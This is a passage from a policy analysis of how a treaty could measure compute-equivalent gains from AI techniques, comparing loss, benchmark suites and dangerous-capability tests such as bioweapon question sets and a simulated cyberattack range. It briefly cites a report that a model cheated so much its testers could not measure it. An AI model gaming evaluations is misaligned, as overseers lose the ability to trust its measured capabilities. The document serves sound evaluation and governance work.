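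A gain measured precisely at small scale may not match the gain in a large run. Josephson separates techniques that help at every size from those that help only with a lot of compute, and puts the transformer in the second group, with a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale. Some techniques in that group did nothing for his small model or made it worse, so a rule that relied on a single small run would permit them. He thinks techniques that need a lot of compute account for nearly all of the historical gain.

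Because loss changes smoothly with compute, inspectors can sometimes estimate a technique's gain at large scale from small runs. They fit one curve to the baseline and another to the technique, then extend both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did this for the transformer and the older LSTM. From small models, it extrapolated a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, fairly close to the 60-fold gain that Ho's group had estimated from published models. But this works only if the technique's curve is already steeper than the baseline's in the small runs. If the technique hurts small models and helps only large ones, the extrapolation will wrongly predict that it hurts large ones too.

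### Does lower loss mean greater ability?

Among base models, which have had no post-training, lower loss usually goes with higher benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues scored 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured bits per character on recent text matched to each subject, taken from web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers. Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each subject. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models scored higher than expected from their loss and had probably trained on benchmark questions.

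This result supports a rule less strongly than it seems to. The general-purpose models ran from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, and over such a range most sensible measures of quality would rise together. Inspectors have to judge much smaller differences, between two models trained with the same compute. Average scores were typically 3.1 points off the line. On a benchmark where tenfold compute adds 12 points, as Epoch AI found for GPQA Diamond, that error is equivalent to a 1.8-fold difference in compute.

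Mayilvahanan and colleagues come closer to the comparison a rule needs, because they changed one part of the training at a time. Using more than 6,000 saved versions of models, they compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or no effect on the relationship between the two losses. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, barely shifted it. Changing the training text shifted it substantially, and just removing duplicates from one collection had a visible effect.

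Two models trained on the same text and with the same loss should therefore perform about equally well on tasks. If they were trained on different text, equal loss is much weaker evidence of how they compare. But the study measured task performance with another loss, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that accuracy would match as closely.

Models trained on the same text can also perform differently on downstream tasks despite having nearly the same loss. Liu and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words until their loss could fall no further, and found that more training still improved their performance on classification tasks. Larger models also beat smaller ones with almost the same loss. Loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, but fine-tuning also builds on its internal features, which can differ even when the probabilities are the same. Models trained on natural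 text rarely get so close to the minimum loss, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness, meaning that small changes to a model's parameters barely raise its loss. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found no support for that explanation in fine-tuned models. Among its runs with the same starting model and data, those with lower loss on held-out examples tended to produce answers that were judged better, but the rank correlation ranged from a weak −0.38 to a strong −0.88.

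Weight decay, an optimiser setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, is a more practical exception. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with different weight decay values and then fine-tuned them on reasoning problems. For a one-billion-parameter model with a long training run, the standard value of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning. Switching from 0.1 to 0.3 would therefore have a gain below 1 when measured by loss, even though it produces a better finished model.

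*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes a similar reversal between two network shapes. After 250 billion tokens, a wide model with 64 layers had a clearly lower training loss than a narrow one with 256 layers, but did slightly worse on tasks. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), models of 16 million parameters had clearly different perplexities, but after full fine-tuning they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Models that small may have had too little ability for their scores to differ much. These reversals are mostly modest and would matter mainly for techniques near the threshold.

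Average loss can also hide how well a model would do with many attempts at each problem. Suppose model A gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 100 on every problem, while model B gives it 1 in 2 on three quarters of the problems and 1 in 100,000 on the rest. Model B has the lower average loss on the correct answers, 3.4 compared with 4.6. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, model A would solve nearly all the problems and model B only about three quarters.

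Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that success over many attempts depends on coverage, which measures how often a model gives good answers far too little probability. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse during training while a measure equivalent to loss kept improving. This matters for the rule because reinforcement learning also relies on repeated attempts, and the model has to produce some correct answers before a developer can reward them. In the example, model A might be the better starting point despite its higher loss.

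### Why post-training escapes loss

Loss on ordinary text measures how well a model predicts what people wrote. Post-training usually aims at something else, such as following instructions or getting the right answer, and can make the model a worse predictor. Suppose two words fit equally well at some point in a text, and people use each half the time. A base model gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss there is 0.69. After training that makes its style more consistent, the model might give one word 0.9 and the other 0.1. Its average loss there rises to 1.20, although its writing is no worse.

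*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi et al., 2024) found this pattern when it compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting web text, scientific papers, news and even chat data similar to their training data. The gap remained after both versions were trained further on text like the test text. When generating text, the RLHF models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

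Measured by loss, RLHF therefore has a gain below 1. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, which used the same kind of training, had a gain in the thousands on following instructions, though this estimate is probably inflated.

Loss is also poorly suited to measuring gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning. In a loss test, the model must predict each token of a fixed text without first writing out its reasoning, so an ability that depends on pages of working can hardly show up. Li and colleagues studied only RLHF, and reasoning training may affect loss on ordinary text more or less than RLHF does.

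Training a model to use tools can improve its benchmark scores without lowering its loss. *Toolformer* (2023) compares two copies of GPT-J that were further trained on the same web text, except that one copy's text also contained calls to tools such as a calculator and a search engine. With the tools switched off, both copies had a perplexity of 10.5 on held-out web text and 10.3 on Wikipedia articles. Learning to use tools therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of 1 on loss, meaning no improvement, compared with over 20 on some benchmarks.

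A worse loss can still be a sign of real damage. *ToolWeaver* (2026) tests ToolGen, which gives every tool a new token, on Llama-3-8B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text reached 104.54, and the average score on general benchmarks fell from 66.81 to 43.87 per cent, so loss correctly indicated that the model had become less capable in general, whatever it had learned about tools.

The studies that make loss look dependable mostly leave out post-training and methods that use more compute when the model answers. Josephson excluded both. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, on the grounds that fine-tuned ones no longer predict arbitrary text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* does not cover reasoning models.

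People who measure AI progress disagree about whether perplexity is still a suitable metric. Critics argue that it misses the gains from reasoning training because only pre-training lowers it, and that benchmarks are now the best measurable proxy for practical performance. Others prefer to measure efficiency separately from new kinds of ability. They point out that better training data also raises benchmark scores but does little to lower perplexity on a fixed text, so perplexity isolates improvements in the learning algorithm.

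That separation helps explain past progress, but it is a poor basis for the November agreement because the drafters also want to restrict better data and reinforcement learning.

### Which text?

Even for pre-training, a loss metric must specify the text on which loss is measured. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes RETRO, a method that lets a model look up similar passages in a database while it predicts. Its gain on C4, a collection of web pages, was 8 for one pair of models and 17 for another. The gain was 43 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and there was almost no improvement on Curation Corpus.

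With a threshold of 3, RETRO would be illegal on C4 and WikiText-103 but legal on Curation Corpus. With a threshold of 20, it would be illegal only on WikiText-103. Retrieval probably helps most when the database contains passages similar to the test text, so the database's contents may partly explain these differences.

Ordinary fine-tuning can produce a similar split. Toolformer reports that further training GPT-J on web text lowered its perplexity on that kind of text from 10.6 to 10.5 but raised its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 9.9 to 10.3. The same training would have a gain above 1 on web text and below 1 on Wikipedia.

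The coalition's technical body could address this by fixing one varied mixture of text, keeping it secret and scoring every technique on it. Huang and colleagues' results suggest this is practical. The correlation between loss and benchmark scores stopped improving once the text reached about 3 million characters, so even a modest collection could include many subjects. For mathematics problems that models solve by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers also tracked performance better than loss on either source alone. Inspectors could replace the text regularly, before models could train on it, and rescoring the saved baseline models would take little compute.

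Measuring loss on a fixed mixture of text would give every technique a single gain, and keeping the text secret would make it harder to tailor a technique to it. But researchers then could not calculate their own legal position exactly. Publishing a sample from the same sources would help, although a technique near the threshold could still be above it on one text and below it on the other.

Measuring loss on a mixture of texts still requires someone to decide how much each subject counts. If most of the text is ordinary prose, a large improvement in one technical subject hardly changes the average. Drafters could add more text that demands difficult reasoning, such as worked solutions to hard problems. The more they added, the more the metric would resemble a task suite scored by loss, and models still couldn't work out an answer before being scored.

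### Loss applied to the four techniques

Loss is a good metric for **a better optimiser**. Changing the optimiser doesn't change the training text, so the findings of Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that lower loss will bring better performance on tasks. Inspectors can measure the gain in small runs, and in the one comparison of two common optimisers it hardly changed with scale. The weight-decay results show that optimiser settings can improve a finished model without lowering its loss, so the rule would miss some improvements, but it should catch most large savings of compute.

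A threshold based on loss would almost certainly permit reinforcement learning for longer reasoning. The technique's compute-equivalent gain measured on loss is probably near or below 1, whereas Epoch AI's central estimate from benchmarks is about 10. Lowering the threshold would not help, because even a threshold of 1 permits a technique that leaves loss unchanged.

**Fine-tuning on cleaned mathematics text** might or might not be restricted, depending on the text used to measure loss. On general web text, the compute-equivalent gain might well be below 1, as it was for GPT-J on Wikipedia articles. The gain could be large on mathematics papers, and Huang and colleagues found that loss on such papers tracks mathematical ability much better than loss on web pages does. A threshold based on loss over a secret mixture of texts would restrict the technique only if the mixture contained enough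 mathematics.

Measuring loss on a broad mixture of text can greatly dilute the gain from adding specialist biology text. If the addition cuts reducible loss by 10 per cent on biology text and changes nothing else, the gain on biology text alone is 8.2 with b at 0.05. In a mixture with 2 per cent biology and about the same reducible loss in every subject, total reducible loss falls by only 0.2 per cent, for a gain of 1.04. If the new text also displaced enough general text to raise reducible loss on everything else by 0.3 per cent, the gain would drop to 0.98. Even without that side effect, biology would have to make up more than half of the mixture for the gain to exceed a threshold of 3, and such a mixture would be a poor measure of general ability.

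## Broad task suites as the reference metric

A task suite scores a finished model's answers, so it can capture post-training gains that loss misses. What it measures is also closer to what most people mean by capability. But drafters have to decide how to combine the test results into a single gain, and the small models that a declarant may legally train fail most of the hard tests.

### Averaging scores or averaging gains

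The simplest suite score is the plain average of the percentages on each test. A weighted index counts some tests more than others. With either one, the result depends on whether inspectors average the scores first and read a single gain off the combined baseline curve, or calculate a gain for each test and then average the gains.

Suppose again that tenfold compute adds 10 points on one test and 30 on another, and that a technique adds 10 points on each. The average score then rises by 20 points with tenfold compute and by 10 with the technique, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10^(10/20), or about 3.2. Calculating the gain separately for each test gives 10 and about 2.2, whose geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 4.6. With a threshold of 4, the technique would be legal if the scores are averaged first and illegal if the separate gains are averaged.

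The two methods weight the tests differently. If a technique adds dᵢ points to test i, and tenfold compute adds bᵢ points, averaging the scores first gives

log₁₀ CEG = (d₁ + d₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …)

This is an average of the separate log gains, dᵢ/bᵢ, weighted by bᵢ, so a test that barely responds to extra compute gets little weight. The geometric mean weights every test equally, so a single flat baseline curve can dominate it. The last column of the table adds a third test, on which tenfold compute adds only 2 points and the technique again adds 10.

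| Method | Gain with two tests | Gain with the flat test added |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores first | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Harmonic mean of the gains | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Geometric mean of the gains | 4.6 | 129 |
| Arithmetic mean of the gains | 6.1 | about 33,000 |

Averaging the scores first gives a much more stable result, but it can hide a real advance. If the technique helped only on the flat test, its gain would be just 1.7, even though that might be the one test where it does something that more compute cannot.

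Computer scientists have long had the same problem with software speedups. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (Touati, 2009) gives the example of an optimisation that cuts one program's running time from 3 seconds to 1 and another's from 3,600 seconds to 3,428. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of the two speedups are about 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6, yet the total running time falls by less than 5 per cent. Touati rejects all three means and recommends explicit weights, such as each program's share of the running time. Tests of AI have no natural equivalent of running time, so negotiators would have to choose the weights by deciding which abilities matter.

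### A single scale for many tests

A plain average also requires a score for every model on every test, and tests at their floor or ceiling add nothing to the comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) avoids both problems by estimating a single underlying ability for each model. Epoch AI uses the same method on a different scale for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method starts from an assumption about how ability produces scores. Model m has a capability C_m, and benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

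score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 4, a model scores 12 per cent if it is half a unit below that level and 88 per cent if it is half a unit above. A steep slope means the questions are all about equally hard, so scores climb quickly from floor to ceiling.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score. They therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

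The last step converts capability into compute. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + constant

If a technique raises capability by ΔC at the same compute, the gain is therefore

CEG = e^(ΔC / k)

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. At that value, tenfold compute adds 0.39 units, and a threshold of 3 corresponds to an improvement of about 0.185 units. But k was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, so the same improvement would be a gain of 2.5 with Llama 2 as the baseline and 4.7 with Llama 3.1. A treaty that fixed the baseline recipe would remove this discrepancy, but inspectors would still have to measure that recipe's k accurately.

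The method can place weak and strong models on one scale even if they share no tests, as long as other models connect the tests. It also has weaknesses that would matter in law. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. Adding new models or tests changes the estimates for old ones, so a technique could become illegal without anyone retesting it. Drafters could prevent that by freezing the tests' difficulties and slopes and estimating only the capabilities of the two models being compared.

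A single number also leaves out specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than the statistical model predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. If a technique improves performance in only one subject, the fitted capability rises a little and the rest of the improvement becomes unexplained error.

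### How well suites track capability

A good suite should predict performance on work outside it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates, which combine benchmark scores, with time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability estimates explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond scores explained 75 per cent, and the median benchmark among the 18 with enough data explained 62 per cent. Six single benchmarks did better than the combined estimate, but each of those comparisons used at most 13 models, about half as many as the combined estimate could use. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so this is evidence about one kind of useful ability.

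The best capability score also began rising about 90 per cent faster in 2024, according to Epoch AI. It notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Loss on fixed text would probably have missed much of this change. The exact date and size are less certain. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average.

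### Small models and hard tests

A declarant would normally have to test a new pre-training method below 10^22 FLOP, where suites are least reliable. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined how well small models predict the results of larger ones. They compared models trained on 25 bodies of text and checked how often the better of two models at 150 million parameters was also the better at one billion (guessing would be right half the time).

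They did this with the usual scores, such as the percentage of correct answers, and with bits per byte on the correct answer, which measures how much probability the model gives that answer.

| Test | Correct predictions from usual score | Correct predictions from bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 46% | 77% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74% | 96% |
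| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 89% | 92% |
| Average of 30 tests | 77% | 84% |

On mathematics, the usual scores of these small models were no more informative than a coin toss, because the models solved almost nothing. The legal limit allows larger runs, up to about 17 times the roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. But a test on which those larger models also solve almost nothing would have the same problem.

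Averaging over a suite can hide a failure to predict some of its tests. When Heineman and colleagues used models of up to one billion parameters to predict the usual scores of a model with 13 billion, the error was 2.3 per cent for the average of all 30 tests but 46 per cent for the average of the six mathematics tests.

Scores also fluctuate during training. Over the last 30 saved versions of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 points. If ten times as much compute raises a test score by 10 points, a 1.7-point difference is equivalent to 1.5 times as much compute. Inspectors can reduce this noise by averaging scores across several saved versions, which requires no extra training. They can also drop unreliable parts of a test. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 selected MMLU subjects predicted larger models' rankings slightly better than the full set.

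Bits per byte is a stronger remedy for the floor, but it gives up the main advantage of a suite because the metric becomes loss on answers. Like loss on ordinary text, this misses most of what reasoning training adds. Bits per byte suits research on optimisers and general training text much better than research on post-training.

### Whether sudden jumps are real

Some abilities seem to be absent in small models and then to appear abruptly in larger ones. Researchers call these abilities emergent. If the jumps are real, a technique could look useless in a legally permitted test and still provide a dangerous ability in a larger run.

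Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit sum and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it answers about 1 problem in 1,000 correctly. At 80 per cent per digit it answers 11 per cent correctly, and at 95 per cent it answers 60 per cent. Steady progress on digits therefore looks like a sudden ability to add. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows more generally that if an underlying score rises smoothly with the logarithm of scale, a pass mark can turn it into a jump from 0 to 1.

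Partial credit would let inspectors detect progress below the pass mark. A technique that raised accuracy per digit from 50 to 60 per cent would lift the share of fully correct ten-digit answers only from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, which a test of a few hundred problems could easily miss. A reasonable objection is that partial credit measures something other than mastery of the task, since a sum with nine correct digits is still wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute also concerns whether a score reflects actual mastery.

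Smoother scoring doesn't remove every jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, using the probability they gave the correct choice. It also used the Brier score, which measures the error in all the probabilities. Both measures still improved sharply once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists further exceptions in modular arithmetic and translation. It also criticises the criterion Schaeffer's group used to count jumps, because scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent from four successively larger models would not count as a jump.

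Chance can determine whether a model falls above or below a jump in performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated the same training with different random starting points and tested whether the models could add longer numbers than they had trained on. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. On such a task, a single run could by luck show a gain far above or below the threshold, so inspectors would need to repeat both the baseline run and the run with the technique.

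The evidence therefore suggests that partial credit reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the field and reaches the same conclusion about well-chosen metrics.

### Irregular baseline curves

Jumps are only one kind of irregularity. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent) as loss on general text fell. On the rest, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse, changed direction or showed no trend.

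If the baseline score rises with compute, falls and rises again, it reaches the same score at several amounts of compute, and the rule would have to specify which one to use when calculating a gain. An average over a broad suite is less likely to change direction than the score on a single test, but drafters would have to check this for their own suite.

Details of the test can also change the curve. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that used some of the same training texts and tasks. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, gave an irregular curve in one project and a clean one in the other. The projects differed in model design and question format, and one offered fewer answer choices. A treaty would therefore have to specify the exact prompts and answer choices as well as the list of tests.

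This evidence has limits. Both projects studied fairly small models, and at least one apparent failure, the lack of a trend on the yes-or-no test BoolQ in one project, occurred because the models were too similar in loss. Inspectors could avoid that by training baseline models over a wider range of compute. The 39 per cent figure describes tasks that researchers had already chosen for other purposes. Drafters could keep only the tasks that behave well on the baseline recipe, but the suite would then be narrower.

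### Ceilings, faulty questions and practice

Strong models create the opposite problem by scoring near the maximum. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. With so little room left for improvement, the test can no longer distinguish a better model from the best existing one.

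A halt on frontier AI would slow this process, because developers could no longer train much stronger models. But existing models would remain, and a declarant testing post-training would start from one of them. A suite would therefore need both easy tests for small new models and hard tests for strong existing ones.

Some apparent ceilings come from faulty questions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem properly might therefore score no more than 84 per cent, and the baseline curve would flatten well before 100. Because the curve is flat there, a small improvement in score would produce an exaggerated compute-equivalent gain.

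Heineman and colleagues found a low-effort way to look for such faults. An earlier review of MMLU had identified 20 subjects in which at least 5 per cent of the questions contained errors. Half of those subjects were also among the 20 that distinguished models least reliably. Inspectors could use unreliable results to decide which questions experts should check first.

Models can also score higher because they were trained for the test. In the worst case, their training text includes the questions and answers. More commonly, and legitimately, developers train them on similar questions in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in a 2024 paper, and argue that it can explain why one family of models seems better than another. They propose training every model on the same practice material before comparing them.

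Under a research rule, giving models equal practice would prevent a technique from being restricted merely because it taught a model how to answer multiple-choice questions. The extra fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the main training run. But when a technique consists of better training data, practice is hard to separate from real learning. Worked mathematics problems teach both mathematics and the format of a mathematics test, so equal practice would remove some of the real gain from the measurement.

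Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such practice by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant. A real difference of that size would be equivalent to about doubling the training compute. That error would be small in a survey of AI progress but serious when the threshold is 3.

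Keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly would protect against leaks better. However, each new set could differ in difficulty, and a technique's legal status should not depend on the year of the test. With the latent-ability method, inspectors can correct for this by running saved baseline models on both the old and new questions to place both sets on the same scale. Rerunning the models is cheap, but paying experts to write and check new questions in every subject costs more. Keeping the questions private would also prevent the public scrutiny that might have caught faulty ones.

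### A threshold of 3 on different metrics

Published estimates of algorithmic progress show how much the choice of metric could change what a threshold means. Each estimate is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls in a year.

| Estimate | Metric | What it compares | Yearly factor | Time to reach a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's group, 2024 | Loss | Pre-training methods, 2012–2023 | 3 | 12 months |
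| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Latent ability | The most capable models over time | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 7 months |
| Ho and colleagues, direct check | Latent ability | Later, cheaper models that match earlier ones | 10 (range 2 to 400) | 6 months |
| MIRI, median | Averaged benchmark index | Later, cheaper models that match earlier ones | 16 | 5 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Averaged benchmark index | Later, cheaper models that match earlier ones | 60 | 3 months |

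The last two figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses an index published by the company Artificial Analysis. The estimates differ by a factor of 20, but only part of that difference comes from the choice between loss and benchmarks.

The last three rows measure catch-up progress. Frontier progress measures how much the most capable models improve at a given amount of compute because of better methods. Catching up can be faster because developers know the goal is possible and can train on the stronger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues estimated both kinds of progress from the same index, with central figures of 6 and 10.

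The way the results are averaged matters more. MIRI calculated a separate rate for each of 12 capability levels, and the rates ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. With the same data and metric, the median rate was 16-fold a year, while a weighted average of the rates' logarithms gave nearly 60-fold.

The metric changed in the remaining two steps. Going from loss to latent ability doubled the rate from 3 to 6, but the later estimate also covers more recent years and includes post-training. Going from one benchmark index to another raised it from 10 to 16, but the selection of models also changed. Together, these steps account for a factor of about 3 at most. This breakdown is approximate because all the ranges are wide. MIRI expects a rate of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

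Even a twofold difference would matter to drafters. On loss, a threshold of 3 restricts any single technique worth at least a year of the field's past progress. If progress on a suite is 6-fold a year, the same threshold restricts techniques worth as little as seven months. Negotiators who wanted to restrict only techniques worth a year or more would need a threshold of 3 for loss or 6 for the suite.

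### Suites applied to the four techniques

A threshold based on a task suite would restrict a better optimiser if it saved a lot of compute, but the suite would measure the gain less precisely than loss does. The optimiser's lower loss should raise scores on most tests, and inspectors could rely on the easier tests and average scores across several saved models to reduce noise. For a technique with a gain between about 2 and 4, they would probably need repeated runs to judge it fairly.

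A suite measures gains from reinforcement learning for longer reasoning much better than loss does. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1, which OpenAI probably built from it, has 2.28. Their average k converts that difference to a compute-equivalent gain of about 21, and the k values for the separate Llama families give gains from 13 to 70. These baselines are not OpenAI's own, and other changes may have contributed to o1. Even the lowest figure is far above a threshold of 3, though, and Epoch AI's estimates for single tests also centre near 10.

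The declarant could apply the training to a strong existing model, so small models would not be an obstacle here. Inspectors could build the baseline curve from older models in the same family, without training new ones above the legal limit. If the starting model was already the largest in its family, they would have to extrapolate the curve.

Whether fine-tuning on cleaned mathematics text is restricted depends on how much of the suite is mathematics. Suppose tenfold compute adds 15 points to every test, and the technique adds 20 points to mathematics tests and nothing to the rest. If one test in ten is mathematics, the technique raises the average by 2 points, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. The gain passes the threshold of 3 only when mathematics makes up more than about 36 per cent of the suite. But a rule that took the arithmetic mean of the separate gains would get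 3.05 with only one mathematics test in ten, and would restrict the technique. Transfer to programming or science would raise these gains.

Adding specialist biology text would almost certainly be legal. If biology makes up 5 per cent of the same suite and those scores rise by 20 points, the compute-equivalent gain is about 1.2. If the new text displaced enough general text to lower every other score by one point, the gain would be about 1.0. Giving biology much more weight would make the suite closer to a test of one dangerous subject than to a measure of general capability.

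## Dangerous-capability tests as the reference metric

A test of weapons-related biology could show a much larger gain from specialist biology text than loss or a broad suite would. The argument for using such tests as the reference metric is that they measure a model's ability to cause the particular harms the rule exists to prevent.

This argument works better for a rule against weapons than for a rule against superintelligence, and the tests still fall short of measuring real harm. They are also hard to use in practice because most of them detect nothing in models small enough to train legally.

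### What the tests score

The cheapest biology tests are question sets. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice set on knowledge that relates to biological weapons but is harmless in itself. The score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing gets 25 per cent. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent. They therefore also used a harder subset of 868 questions that excludes those three other models could answer from the options alone.

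A laboratory trial measures whether a model helps people do practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, randomly assigning about half to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Assessors who did not know each participant's group judged which tasks the participant had completed. The main score was the share of each group that completed the three core tasks.

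To test how well models can carry out cyberattacks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must take over by completing a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Evaluators record how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

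METR's time horizon is a common measure of how well a model works on its own. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and records how consistently it completes each one. The usual figure is the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate.

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, is closer to AI research. It has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. Evaluators score each result on a scale where the starting solution gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1.

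### A list of harms or general ability?

The November agreement is aimed at superintelligence, which could cause harm in ways no drafter foresaw. A list of tests covers only dangers somebody thought to include. A technique that made models much better at persuasion or long-term planning might not change any score on the list.

Tests of a model's ability to do AI research avoid much of this problem. A model with that ability could help its developers build a more capable model, so the ability matters whatever harm might come later. Drafters could therefore leave out biology and cyber and use only AI-research tasks. But the metric would then mostly measure programming and experimental work, and might miss techniques that make models more dangerous in other ways.

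A list of harms can also conflict with the agreement's exemption for drug discovery. If a score on weapons-related biology were the reference metric, the rule could restrict training text that helps a model design medicines. Governments might accept this, but they would have to rewrite the exemption.

### From a score to a harm

Question sets can make a model look more useful to an attacker than it is. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, though, 5.2 per cent of people with access to models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On one task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

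The models may still have helped. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without, so chance could easily have hidden a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Later models may help more than those of mid-2025, but drafters could not assume that a gain on a question set means an equal gain in a laboratory.

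The Last Ones is more realistic than a question set, but its simulated network has no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes. A real company's security staff might stop an attack that succeeds in the simulation. METR's time horizon is further from any specific harm, because the ability to complete long software tasks is also useful for legitimate work.

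### Models too small to score

Even if a test measured a dangerous ability perfectly, a model could score higher on it without becoming dangerous. Suppose a technique takes a small model from knowing almost nothing about pathogens to knowing slightly more. The technique's compute-equivalent gain could be 5, even though neither version of the model could help anyone cause harm. The gain still matters because someone could later use the technique on a much larger model.

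Gains in small models are difficult to measure, however. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, could not train models large enough to give useful results on real dangerous capabilities, so they studied medical knowledge instead. Even for medicine, their smaller models were too weak for multiple-choice tests to be informative, so they used those tests only on their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, a model of that size takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP to train.

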